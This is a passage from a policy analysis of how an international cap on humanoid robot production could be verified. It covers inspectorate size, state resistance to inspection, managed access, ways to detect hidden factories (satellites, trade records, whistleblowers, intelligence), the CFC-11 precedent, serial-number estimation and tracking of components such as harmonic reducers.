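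| Robot factories (illustration) | 5,000 | 400 | One three-day visit a year |

An inspectorate of 400 would be larger than any international inspectorate in the table, but far smaller than the US meat inspection service. If each inspector cost $300,000 a year, including travel and support, the total would be $120 million. Plan A would charge the same amount for permits for 600 robots. Funding therefore looks like a minor obstacle if a treaty guarantees it. The IAEA has had no such guarantee for its work in Iran. Applying the nuclear deal and a related agreement on wider access there costs an estimated €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million comes from contributions outside the agency's regular budget.

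The assumption that each inspector can spend 150 days a year at factories is probably too optimistic. IAEA inspectors each spend roughly 50 days a year in the field, including travel (about 14,000 days in total). They need the rest of their time for training, preparation and analysing their findings. At 50 days each, the robot scheme would need 1,200 inspectors.

One visit a year may also be too few. The IAEA (2026) sets "timeliness goals" that determine how often and how intensively its inspectors check nuclear material. For highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the usual interval is a month, because a country could quickly turn the uranium into a bomb. Monthly visits to 5,000 robot factories would take 4,800 inspectors, even if each spent 150 days a year on inspections. Keeping a permanent team of 30 at each factory, as at Votkinsk, would take 150,000 inspectors.

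Inspectors could station permanent teams at the ten largest humanoid factories and rely on cameras, seals and an annual visit for the others. The permanent teams would take 300 people and might cover most of the industry's output. The smaller factories would still need the annual visits, partly because a large maker could move its extra production to one of them.

### Why governments might refuse

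The main obstacle may be that governments don't want foreign inspectors in their factories. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, make this argument in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, quote its central claim that a country must reveal enough to prove it is complying, but what it reveals might also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is possible only if the inspected country can safely allow enough openness to expose cheating. For many weapons it can't, so two countries might be unable to agree on a limit even if both would prefer one to an arms race.

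In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman notes that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included people gathering intelligence, which both sides quietly accepted. Other countries have had more reason to object. In 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American officials confirmed that the United States had used the UN's weapons inspections there as cover for spying on the Iraqi government.

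Israel and the United States may have made the problem worse by bombing several sites that Iran had declared to the IAEA. There is no public proof that inspectors' information helped to choose the targets, and both attackers have large intelligence services. But a government deciding whether to declare its robot factories could reasonably worry that doing so would give its enemies a list of targets. Vaynman thinks this part of the problem cannot be removed, because inspectors need to know where the factories are.

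Goods with both civil and military uses make the trade-off harder still. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an observer can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use it. If the two forms look alike, inspectors need to get closer. If the technology is widely used, inspectors who get close will see many things unrelated to the agreement. The study covered 24 weapons technologies in 29 episodes and found the following pattern.

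| | Military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart | They are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements with few problems over information | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that limit what inspectors can see | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

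They call the combination in the bottom right a "dead zone". In one of their examples, which is close to the subject here, an agreement limits armed drones, and inspectors visit civilian drone factories to check that none are secretly building armed ones. The visits would show a rival how many military drones the inspected country could make in a war, and which factories to bomb or sabotage first. Inspectors might also learn how a company makes the advanced power systems in its commercial drones.

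Most robots seem to belong in the dead zone too. Humanoids that carry boxes in a warehouse could carry ammunition, and the same factory can make robots for both uses. But if a cap counted every robot, whatever its purpose, inspectors wouldn't have to tell military robots from civilian ones. They would need to count the machines leaving the factory, but not check their software or intended customer. However, governments would be limiting useful civilian machines as well as weapons, which Vaynman and Volpe say states don't want to do. Inspectors would also still see inside factories that a country might need in a war.

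Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. They relied on their own judgment of which technologies were easy to tell apart and which had many uses, and 29 episodes is a small number for separating the effect of technology from that of politics. Governments may have declined to limit drones and cyber weapons simply because they are so useful.

### Trade secrets

Companies also have secrets to protect. A visitor to a robot factory could learn how long each step takes, how many robots fail their tests, who supplies the gears and how engineers calibrate the joints. Production figures could reveal that sales are falling, which a company may not want competitors to know. Inspectors might later take jobs with those competitors.

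The chemical industry's record is encouraging on this point. The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 industrial inspections, many at companies with valuable formulas, and the main American chemical trade association helped shape the rules and supported the convention. But those inspectors mostly need to confirm that certain chemicals are absent. Inspectors enforcing a cap on robots would have to know how many machines a company makes, which is one of the facts it would most like to keep private.

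### Ways to reveal less

One answer to this objection is managed access, in which the owner hides sensitive things that inspectors don't need to see. When one country demands an inspection of another under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the hosts may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers and restrict chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present. They may also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing them all. In a robot factory, the owner could cover the calibration screens and lead inspectors along a fixed route to the finished machines. But every room kept closed would weaken the inspection, because it might contain a second assembly line. Letting inspectors choose some of the rooms they enter would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

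Automated counting could reveal even less. A scanner at the gate could check whether each crate holds a robot and report only the daily total. Nuclear disarmament researchers have been trying to build similar devices for warheads. Vaynman describes information barriers, which hold back sensitive measurements and pass on as much of the rest as possible, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two objects are the same without revealing what they look like. Such a proof might show that a crate contains a licensed model and not a more capable one.

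Making both sides trust the device is difficult. The factory's government needs to know that it isn't secretly recording anything else, and the inspectors need to know that nobody has altered it. If the inspectors explain exactly how it works, they may also show the government how to fool it.

The imaging system at Votkinsk caused a dispute of this kind, although the treaty expressly allowed it. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans stored the system's tapes, to its X-ray safety procedures and to the rules for operating it jointly. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant and sat in an American building for more than a week while the two governments argued. The Soviet side then removed it and sent out two more without allowing any of the three through the scanner. Inspectors had to open a canister and examine the railcars by hand instead. The American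 secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, experts from both countries met at the plant, and the scanner was running by the end of the month. The Soviet Union had a strong interest in saving the treaty, but a government that wanted delay could have prolonged such an argument much longer.

A country could also send its own inspectors to its factories and let an international body audit their work, so that few foreigners would see the factories. If national officials made all 5,000 annual visits and international teams repeated 5% of them, the international teams would need 3,000 inspector-days a year, or 20 people working 150 days each. Brazil and Argentina have used a related arrangement for their nuclear plants since the early 1990s. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants through a joint agency, and the IAEA also does its own checks.

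Audited national inspection should work well against a company that is cheating its own government, because the government has good reason to catch it. It is much weaker if the government ordered the cheating, because its inspectors would report whatever it told them to. Other countries would then depend on the 20 auditors, who would visit each factory about once every 20 years. Brazil and Argentina avoid this problem by inspecting each other, but rivals that fear each other's spies would be slower to agree to this.

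### The decline of verified agreements

Governments were once more willing to accept inspections than they are now. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties checked compliance. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to report or consult. States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

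The study is a short post from a two-day research event at Uppsala University, and its categories are loose. It defines verified agreements as those that give an independent body a right of access, but the INF Treaty's inspectors worked for the two governments. It also includes the American–Soviet SALT agreements as examples of independent inspection, whereas Lamberth and Scharre list them among those that relied on each side's own intelligence. Its count of new agreements also leaves out inspections that continue under old ones, including almost everything the IAEA and the OPCW do.

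The decline since the 1990s is large enough that it would probably remain even with tidier categories. Wan and colleagues think that verified agreements need some trust between rivals at a time when both feel very vulnerable, and that this combination disappeared after the hopeful years following the Cold War. A cap on robots would depend above all on the United States and China, which have never had a treaty that lets them inspect each other's weapons. But both admit OPCW inspectors to their chemical plants, so foreign inspection of ordinary factories would not be new to either.

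## Finding production that nobody declared

Visits to declared factories cannot reveal undeclared ones. Nuclear inspectors had this problem for decades. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that early checks against the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed a bomb despite inspections. Every programme that inspectors missed either ended or was discovered before it produced a weapon, and the Iraqi case led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

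The strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failure since then. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and some failures may have gone unnoticed.

A secret robot factory leaves weaker clues than a secret nuclear programme because it needs nothing as unusual as uranium or plutonium, which few legitimate businesses handle. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of evidence that one country can gather about another without permission: satellite images, energy use, customs records, financial records and whistleblower reports. These methods were meant for data centres and chip plants, and nobody seems to have tested them on robot factories. Any judgment of how well they would work there is therefore an inference from the space, staff and supplies that such a factory needs.

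### Satellite images and electricity records

In a satellite image, a plant assembling 10,000 humanoid robots a year would look much like a furniture factory or a parcel depot. Commercial satellites can distinguish objects less than a metre across, so analysts could count lorries but not see what is in the crates. Infrared images help to find data centres, but a robot plant would probably appear no warmer than the buildings around it.

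Satellites are much better at finding factories that emit an unusual gas, but assembling robots releases no comparable gas. *Satellite observations of nitrous oxide emissions from adipic acid production* (2026) reports measurements over three Chinese plants that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Together, the plants appear to emit 0.68 million tonnes of nitrous oxide a year, more than twice recent estimates for all such plants in the world. Even in this industry, the exact locations of at least six other Chinese plants are uncertain.

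Satellite images are more useful for checking an address that came from another source. The IAEA already uses them this way, to evaluate what governments tell it and to plan inspections. Old images of a suspect building might show when the owner extended it or when lorries started to arrive. Using the images doesn't require the host country's consent, but a careful producer could rent an existing building and change nothing on the outside.

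Electricity records would probably reveal even less. In the earlier example, charging batteries to test 10,000 robots took an average of only 23 kilowatts over the year, about a quarter of what a hidden data centre in a shipping container draws. Lighting, heating and tools would add to the robot factory's electricity use, but wouldn't distinguish it from other factories.

Inspectors couldn't detect undeclared robots by comparing a country's electricity use with its reported robot output, the way economists have checked China's reported growth for exaggeration. Charging a million new robots would take only as much electricity as about 2,000 American homes use. A producer that cast its own metal parts or cut its own gears would use far more, but so do thousands of other metalworking firms.

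A government policing its own companies can ask the utility for these records. Foreign inspectors would need the host's cooperation. Without it, another government would have to steal the data or find its own way to measure the grid. Wasil and colleagues also warn that a violator can disguise its energy use.

### Trade records, bank records and job advertisements

A secret factory also has to buy parts. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of critical parts that far exceed what a country's declared facilities need. For robots, these would include precision gears, motors and joint sensors. A furniture company that imported 300,000 precision gearboxes would stand out, but a maker of packaging machines or hospital equipment might have a good reason to buy them.

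The host country's cooperation isn't necessary if the exporting country shares its customs records. These records don't help if the host makes the parts itself, as China largely could.

Bank records of payments to suppliers could help reveal an undeclared factory. If the parts for a humanoid cost $10,000, a factory making 10,000 humanoids a year would spend $100 million a year on parts. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and in the early 2010s one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. But a payment to a motor supplier is not suspicious in itself, and a violator can divide its purchases among shell companies. Some company registers are public, but investigators would need the host country's help to see domestic payments, leases and tax returns.

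Anyone can read job advertisements for free and without permission. An undeclared robot factory might advertise for technicians who can calibrate joints or test walking machines, but so would any of the more than 140 lawful humanoid makers in China, along with car companies and universities.

Job advertisements might be more useful for finding a known company's undeclared second plant. If each robot takes 40 hours' work, as assumed earlier, a company that declares 1,000 robots a year needs about 22 people to assemble and test them. If it is trying to hire 200, inspectors should ask why. A secret state programme would probably transfer staff from other state companies and never advertise.

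### Fewer workers, fewer witnesses

Unlike a satellite, an employee can tell inspectors what the factory makes, how many robots it makes and where they go. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, including those about chip production. The same should be true of robot production as long as people build the robots.

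Governments can pay for this information. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In a 2016 case, three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The company paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million. If a robot company were fined the $2 billion it had saved on permits for 10,000 robots, the same rule would give an informant at least $200 million. Such rewards would also attract mistaken and malicious reports, for example from competitors. But if inspectors have the right to enter, they can check a report that names a building with a single visit.

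How much this helps depends on how many people know about the factory. Suppose each worker has the same small chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently. The table gives the chance that at least one worker reports it that year.

| Workers | If each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 89% | 20% |
| 22 | 20% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |

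The percentages for each worker are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. With 220 workers, the factory could make 10,000 humanoids a year by the earlier estimate. If machines took over nine-tenths of the work, 22 people could make the same number, and the chance of a report would fall from 89% to 20%. It would probably fall further, because an employer who needs only 22 people can choose them carefully and pay them well. Wasil and colleagues list keeping an organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers, though without automation a smaller organisation also produces less.

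Some witnesses would remain outside the factory, including suppliers, the landlord and former employees, though driverless lorries would leave fewer of them. If AI systems ran the factory, their refusal to take part might partly make up for the loss of human witnesses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. It says this is probably feasible for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones. A secret producer would look for software without this restriction, so it would help only if all sufficiently capable AI systems had it.

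Government programmes are harder to expose than private ones. A worker who reports a secret state factory to foreigners may go to prison, and a reward is worth little to someone who can't leave the country. Wasil and colleagues propose regular face-to-face interviews, because an employer may block other contact with inspectors. But inspectors need the host government's permission to hold interviews, and they have no staff list for an undeclared factory. They could instead interview people at declared factories and suppliers, since some of them might have heard about the undeclared one.

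### Intelligence services

International nuclear inspectors depend heavily on national intelligence agencies to help find secret sites. Baker explains that the agencies, which have spies and satellites, volunteer tips, and the inspectors combine these with their own more limited information to decide where to investigate. The same arrangement could work for robots. An agency might recruit an employee, intercept an order or break into a company's computers. A stolen production schedule would be much better evidence than a satellite image of a factory roof, because it would include the number of robots.

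The host country doesn't have to agree to any of this, but it does have to let inspectors in afterwards. Under the older nuclear agreements, inspectors rarely investigated suspect sites. The stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, made these inspections politically much easier and therefore much more frequent. A robot agreement would need a similar right to quick access, because a producer with a few weeks' warning could move most of an assembly line out of the building.

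Intelligence agencies may keep a tip to themselves to protect a source. They can also be badly wrong. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A government accused of running a secret robot factory would cite this mistake, and inspectors would need evidence they could show to other countries.

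Spies would also find robot production harder to detect than nuclear weapons production. A nuclear programme involves a small number of specialists and unusual facilities, whereas tens of thousands of ordinary buildings could house a robot assembly line. Intelligence agencies would probably be best at detecting a large state programme, because it needs budgets, orders and many officials who know about it. They might never notice a private company making a few thousand extra robots.

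### How scientists caught the makers of CFC-11

Scientists have caught secret, scattered producers at least once, because the product escaped into the air. CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to blow bubbles in insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster as less of it remained in the foam.

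Instead, the decline slowed. At monitoring stations far from any factory, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. In May 2018, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or about 25%.

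Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere can slow the decline in CFC-11 concentrations, and simulations suggested that this might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. But in the simulations, circulation alone did not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases arriving from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2012. Old foam was an unlikely source, because its leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

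Stations in South Korea and Japan were close enough to narrow the search. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined the stations' frequent measurements with models of how air moves. It found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around two provinces, Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, but there were too few stations near other possible sources to tell where the rest came from.

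People then had to find the companies. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, sent undercover investigators to talk to foam makers. EIA's *Blowing It* (July 2018) presents evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used the gas, and describes this as common practice in the industry. According to EIA, laboratory tests of foam samples later confirmed that the gas was present.

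The Chinese government's inspectors found much less. They visited 19 foam companies and detected CFC-11 at one. Six were still under investigation when EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production* described the results. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reports that the environment ministry checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018 and found the gas in raw materials at ten, less than 1% of them. Some companies may have stopped using it, or hidden it, after the scandal became public that summer.

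The government also destroyed two plants that made CFC-11 and seized 29.9 tonnes of it. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* places the raids in Liaoning and Henan, which are not among the provinces Rigby and colleagues identified. The treaty's technical experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, so the seizure was less than a thousandth of one year's output. EIA's campaign leader told Cooling Post that the three illegal plants China had found by then were too small to account for that output.

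Global CFC-11 emissions still fell, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to figures published in 2021. That was some 18,000 tonnes less than the year before and close to the level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014–2017. The most likely explanation is that enforcement in China and elsewhere deterred producers whom inspectors never found. Scientific exposure probably helped, though it may not explain the whole decline. Emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had dropped one or two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017 or 2018.

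This is encouraging for enforcement against small, dispersed producers, if the product leaves a trace. The air stations measured the combined output of every producer, so scientists could show that the treaty was being broken before anyone had located a single plant. Paper records were less reliable. Hou reports that a Chinese industry association compared sales of legal foaming agents with the amount of foam made from 2011 to 2017, found that they matched, and called significant use of CFC-11 impossible.

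Air-monitoring stations can't measure the world's stock of robots this way, because robots release nothing distinctive into the air. Detection was also slow even for CFC-11, with about five years between the start of the rise in emissions and the published report of it. A hidden stock of robots that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

Inspectors may be able to estimate how many robots a company has made after seeing only a few of them. Suppose the company numbers its robots 1, 2, 3 and so on, and inspectors come across five at random, of which the highest is number 240. The company has made at least 240, and probably more, since five random robots are unlikely to include the newest. The inspectors haven't seen 235 of the numbers below 240, and the five robots divide these into five gaps averaging 47 numbers each. The inspectors can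 reasonably guess that there is another gap of 47 above 240, which makes a total of 287 robots.

The general formula is

N = m + m/k − 1,

where N is the estimated total, m is the highest number seen and k is the number of machines in the sample. Here it gives 240 + 240/5 − 1 = 287. The estimate is still rough. If the company had made 435 robots, there would be about a 5% chance that five random ones would all be numbered 240 or lower. With 20 robots and the same highest number, the estimate would be 251, and the total with a 5% chance would fall to about 277.

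Allied analysts used serial numbers to estimate German tank production during the Second World War. Statistical Consultants Ltd compares their results with conventional intelligence, which relied on counting tanks on the battlefield and secretly observing factories. For June 1940 to September 1942, the conventional estimate was about 1,400 tanks a month, and the serial-number estimate was 246. German records examined after the war showed 245. Mental Floss' *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them* gives slightly different figures, 255 for the serial-number estimate and 256 for the records. These are popular accounts, but in both of them the serial-number estimate was within one tank a month of the recorded figure, and the conventional estimate was more than five times that figure.

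The arithmetic was probably easier than interpreting the numbers. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, gave an early account of the work, which also covered tyres and the V-1 and V-2 weapons. Stratigery's *Economic Intelligence* notes that they emphasised how the analysts decoded the format of the numbers and worked out which company had made each item.

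The formula assumes that the serial numbers are consecutive, that they start from a known point, and that the sample is random. A secret producer has no reason to number its robots this way, and could use random codes or no numbers at all. Skipping numbers would make the estimate too high, and reusing them would make it too low. Robots that never left a hidden site could not be in the sample. Even without deception, the estimate could be wrong if the sampled robots all came from one delivery, because their numbers would be close together.

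Serial numbers would be more useful against a licensed company that exceeds its quota. If it declares 10,000 robots a year and customers receive robots numbered up to 14,000, inspectors would have reason to suspect undeclared production. Two robots with the same number would also be suspicious. The company could avoid both problems by keeping the extra robots or selling them only to customers who would hide them.

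### How large a hidden factory would have to be

The table gives a rough idea of what each method might find. None of the figures for robots comes from a test.

| Evidence | Hidden production it might reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images alone | Plants of millions of square feet, making hundreds of thousands of robots a year | Inference from floor space |
| Electricity records | Probably none, unless the plant also makes its own metal parts | Inference from battery charging |
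| Trade and bank records | Tens of thousands a year, mainly if the parts are imported | Inference from the parts required |
| Job advertisements | About 10,000 a year, if the company recruits openly | Inference from staffing |
| Whistleblowers | About 10,000 a year with human assembly, but much larger numbers could escape in an automated plant | Inference from assumed reporting rates |
| Intelligence services | Any amount with a lucky tip, more reliably a large state programme | Inference from the nuclear record |
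| Serial numbers | Excess production by a company that numbers its robots consecutively and sells them | Measured for German tanks, inferred for robots |
| Air monitoring | None | Measured for CFC-11, which robots don't resemble |

Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one covers the weaknesses of another. Three methods that each had a 20% chance of finding a factory in a year would together have a 49% chance if they failed independently. But the failures may not be independent, because a government running a secret programme could falsify the customs records, instruct the banks and threaten the workers all at once.

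Small factories could probably avoid detection by all these methods for several years. Twenty of them, each making 1,000 humanoids a year, would produce 20,000 a year, more than the world made in 2025. That would be a serious breach of a ban, but under Plan A's cap of 80 million for the United States it would be one robot in 4,000, and would matter only if the hidden robots helped to build many more.

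## Tracking parts and materials instead of finished robots

A company that assembles robots in a rented warehouse still needs a source of gears, motors and computers. If only a few companies make one of those parts, inspectors could count the units at those companies' factories and track them to the buyers, instead of searching tens of thousands of ordinary buildings. An unlicensed buyer or a missing batch of parts would then be a sign of an undeclared assembler.

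Tracking parts would not save inspectors many visits, because humanoid production already appears to be concentrated in a few companies. By one count, the five largest humanoid makers have 86% of shipments. MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Gear Reducers Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists about 30 makers of harmonic reducers, the compact gears in many robot joints. The market research firm QYResearch attributes about 90% of 2025 revenue to the ten largest. The main advantage of counting parts is that it might reveal robot makers missing from every list, which visits to declared factories can't do.

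### What goes into a humanoid

Actuators, the units that move the joints, are the largest cost in a humanoid robot. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (April 2026) estimates that they make up 40 to 60% of the cost of parts. Sensors account for 10 to 20%, computers and control electronics for 10 to 15%, and the frame and the battery for 5 to 10% each. The parts typically cost $30,000 to $150,000 in total, although some small Chinese humanoids sell for less. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) forecasts that the parts of an advanced humanoid will cost $11,000 by 2035, including $4,000 for actuators and $1,400 for the hands.

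A humanoid robot has 25 to 35 actuators by Roland Berger's count. Tesla's Optimus has 28 in its body and 50 in its hands. An electric motor spins too fast and with too little force to move a limb directly, so most actuators add a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for force. In a harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup. The plug bends the cup so that the cup's teeth meet those of a rigid outer ring at two points, and the cup turns slowly with almost no looseness between the gears.

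MarketPublishers' *Global Harmonic Drive Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)* (2026) estimates that factories made about 2 million harmonic reducers in 2024, at an average price of $234. An Optimus has roughly 14 of them, according to the investor's blog *Humanoid Robotics* (calypsoresearch, 2026), which would cost about $3,300 at the average price. Two companies, Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan and Leaderdrive of China, together earn over 63% of the world's revenue from the reducers, MarketPublishers says. Most of their reducers go into industrial arms, surgical robots and machines that handle silicon wafers. Fewer than 100,000 reducers went into humanoids in 2025 (MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Harmonic Reducers Market 2026* (2026)), which is at most about 5% of the number made in 2024.

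Some joints use a planetary roller screw, which turns the motor's rotation into a straight push, like a piston. According to the same blog, Optimus also has 14 of these, which cost $1,350 to $2,700 each and make up 19% of its parts bill. The makers include SKF of Sweden, GSA of Switzerland and a few Asian companies. They can't expand production quickly, because the threads need very precise grinding. *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by a German research institute and a consultancy, identifies the supply of grinding machines as a limit on output. Chinese screw makers import most of their grinding machines from Germany, Japan and Switzerland.

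Motors are easier to obtain because car and appliance makers use them by the million. But nearly all robot motors contain strong rare-earth magnets, and McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* puts China's share of the world's capacity to make those magnets at 90%. China also has a 40% share of both precision bearings and encoders, the sensors that measure a joint's position. Japan and Germany supply most of the rest.

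Cameras are plentiful too, although four of the five main suppliers of humanoid vision systems are Chinese, according to a Bank of America analysis that Investor.bg described in 2025. Sensors that measure force and twist in every direction are scarcer. They need slow, careful calibration, and only a few specialised companies sell them. Touch sensors come from scattered start-ups and have no common design.

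Robot batteries come from CATL, LG, Panasonic and other companies that supply electric car makers. A humanoid robot might carry a 2 kWh battery and an electric car a 60 kWh one, so one car's battery would hold enough cells for 30 robots.

### Which parts would make good chokepoints

A part is worth tracking if few companies make it, robot makers can't easily do without it, and it has little use outside robots. The table applies these three tests. The answers are judgments based on the industry studies, since nobody seems to have tried to monitor robot makers this way.

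| Part | Few suppliers? | Hard to do without? | Little use outside robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary roller screws | Yes | Partly, since some designs avoid them | Partly, since other heavy machinery uses them |
| Harmonic reducers | Mostly: ten companies have about 90% of revenue | No, other gears will do | Mostly, if the limit covers all robots |
| Six-way force sensors | Yes | Partly | Mostly, if the limit covers all robots |
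| Onboard computers | Mostly: Nvidia leads | Partly | No |
| Rare-earth magnets | One country, but many companies | Yes | No |
| Motors, bearings and encoders | No | Yes | No |
| Batteries | No | Yes | No |

No part passes all three. Roller screws come closest, but Unitree, one of the two largest humanoid makers, builds its main models without relying on them. Its joints use planetary gears, in which several small gears circle a central one. These gears have more play than harmonic reducers, but they let a joint give way under a blow, which suits a robot that jumps and falls. They also let the controller work out the load on a joint from the motor's current, so the robot needs fewer force sensors. Bezold and colleagues list a third kind of reducer, the cycloidal, and say that all three kinds are proven in industry and available. Inspectors would therefore have to count every precision reducer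 that fits a robot joint, and so watch many more companies.

How well tracking harmonic reducers works also depends on which robots the limit counts. If it covers only humanoids, at least 95% of reducers have lawful uses in other products, and a secret humanoid maker could pose as a maker of industrial arms. If it covers all robots, most reducers go into robots that count toward it. The problem would also shrink if humanoids became common, because they would then use most of the supply. calypsoresearch expects humanoid demand for harmonic reducers in 2028 to be about three times present production capacity, though this is an investor's optimistic forecast.

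Many robot makers also design or build their own actuators. Tesla uses its own motors and gearboxes, and McKinsey says most of the industry has to integrate actuators closely because no standard ones exist yet. Inspectors who watched only independent suppliers would miss parts that robot companies make for themselves. They could track sales of the grinding machines used to make gears. A country could follow a few thousand large machines more easily than millions of gears, but the machines last for decades and also make parts for cars and aircraft.

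### The onboard computer as a control point

Most humanoid makers buy the computer that runs their AI software, usually a module from Nvidia's Jetson series. In *Europe Is Falling Behind in General-Purpose Robotics*, Zvenyhorodskyi (2026) calls companies such as Nvidia "almost indispensable" as suppliers of robot processors. Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* finds that Chinese robot companies also rely heavily on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia's sales records would therefore cover much of the industry. The processors inside the modules come from the concentrated chip factories described earlier.

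The number of robots is also easier to estimate from a count of computers than from a count of gears. A humanoid may have five harmonic reducers or more than 14, depending on the design, but it usually has only one or two main computers. Each computer can carry an electronic serial number that is harder to alter than a stamp on a gear. A supplier might also build computer modules that won't start without a valid permit, although nobody has shown that such a lock would stop a determined owner.

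Robot makers already have alternatives to Nvidia's computers. Tesla adapted the computer from its cars for Optimus, and Qualcomm now sells a processor designed for humanoids. Nvidia's modules also go into drones, factory cameras and university projects, so an order for 500 of them is weak evidence that the buyer is building humanoids.

The computer that does a robot's planning can be somewhere else, connected by radio. Roland Berger says a humanoid needs more than 200 trillion operations a second. Nvidia rates an H100 at about ten times that for the simplest arithmetic, so 16 of them, few enough to fall outside MIRI's draft treaty, could in principle do the heavy computing for about 160 robots. The robots would still need small processors to keep their balance, but those are as common as the chips in washing machines. Tracking onboard computers therefore looks useful for checking what lawful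 manufacturers report, but much less useful against a hidden factory whose operators plan to evade it.

### Checking that the parts add up

A material balance compares the parts that suppliers made with the parts that auditors can find in finished products, stock and scrap. Suppose suppliers make a million reducers in a year and each robot uses 25, enough for 40,000 robots. The auditors find the following:

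| Where the reducers are | Number |
|---|---|
| In 36,000 declared robots | 900,000 |
| In warehouses | 50,000 |
| Scrapped, with proof | 20,000 |
| Missing | 30,000 |

The missing 3% would be enough for 1,200 undeclared robots, but that figure depends heavily on how many reducers each robot uses. At 14 each, the same parts would make about 2,100 robots, and at five each they would make 6,000.

The gap may also come from legitimate repairs. Joints wear out, and Bezold and colleagues saw considerable wear in their tests of humanoids. If each of the 36,000 declared robots needed one new reducer during the year, repairs would use more reducers than the number missing. To check this, auditors would have to collect a worn part for every spare a company bought. The problem would be worse with hands, because Roland Berger says that advanced ones last less than a year in heavy use.

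Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts like these of uranium and plutonium for decades. They call any difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". This difference is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes or goes out with the waste, and every measurement has some error.

At a large plant, even a small percentage of missing material can be enough for many bombs. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, had recovered 206 kilograms less than expected over 25 years, about 3% of the total. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb, so the shortfall amounted to more than 25 bombs' worth. The operator later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay. Nobody showed that any plutonium had been stolen, but for years the accounts alone could not have ruled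 out theft.

Reducers are easier to measure than plutonium because auditors can count them one by one. They are harder to track because they pass through distributors, repair shops and thousands of customers, while plutonium stays in a few guarded plants. As with small hidden factories, 1,200 missing robots would matter much more under a total ban than under a cap of 80 million.

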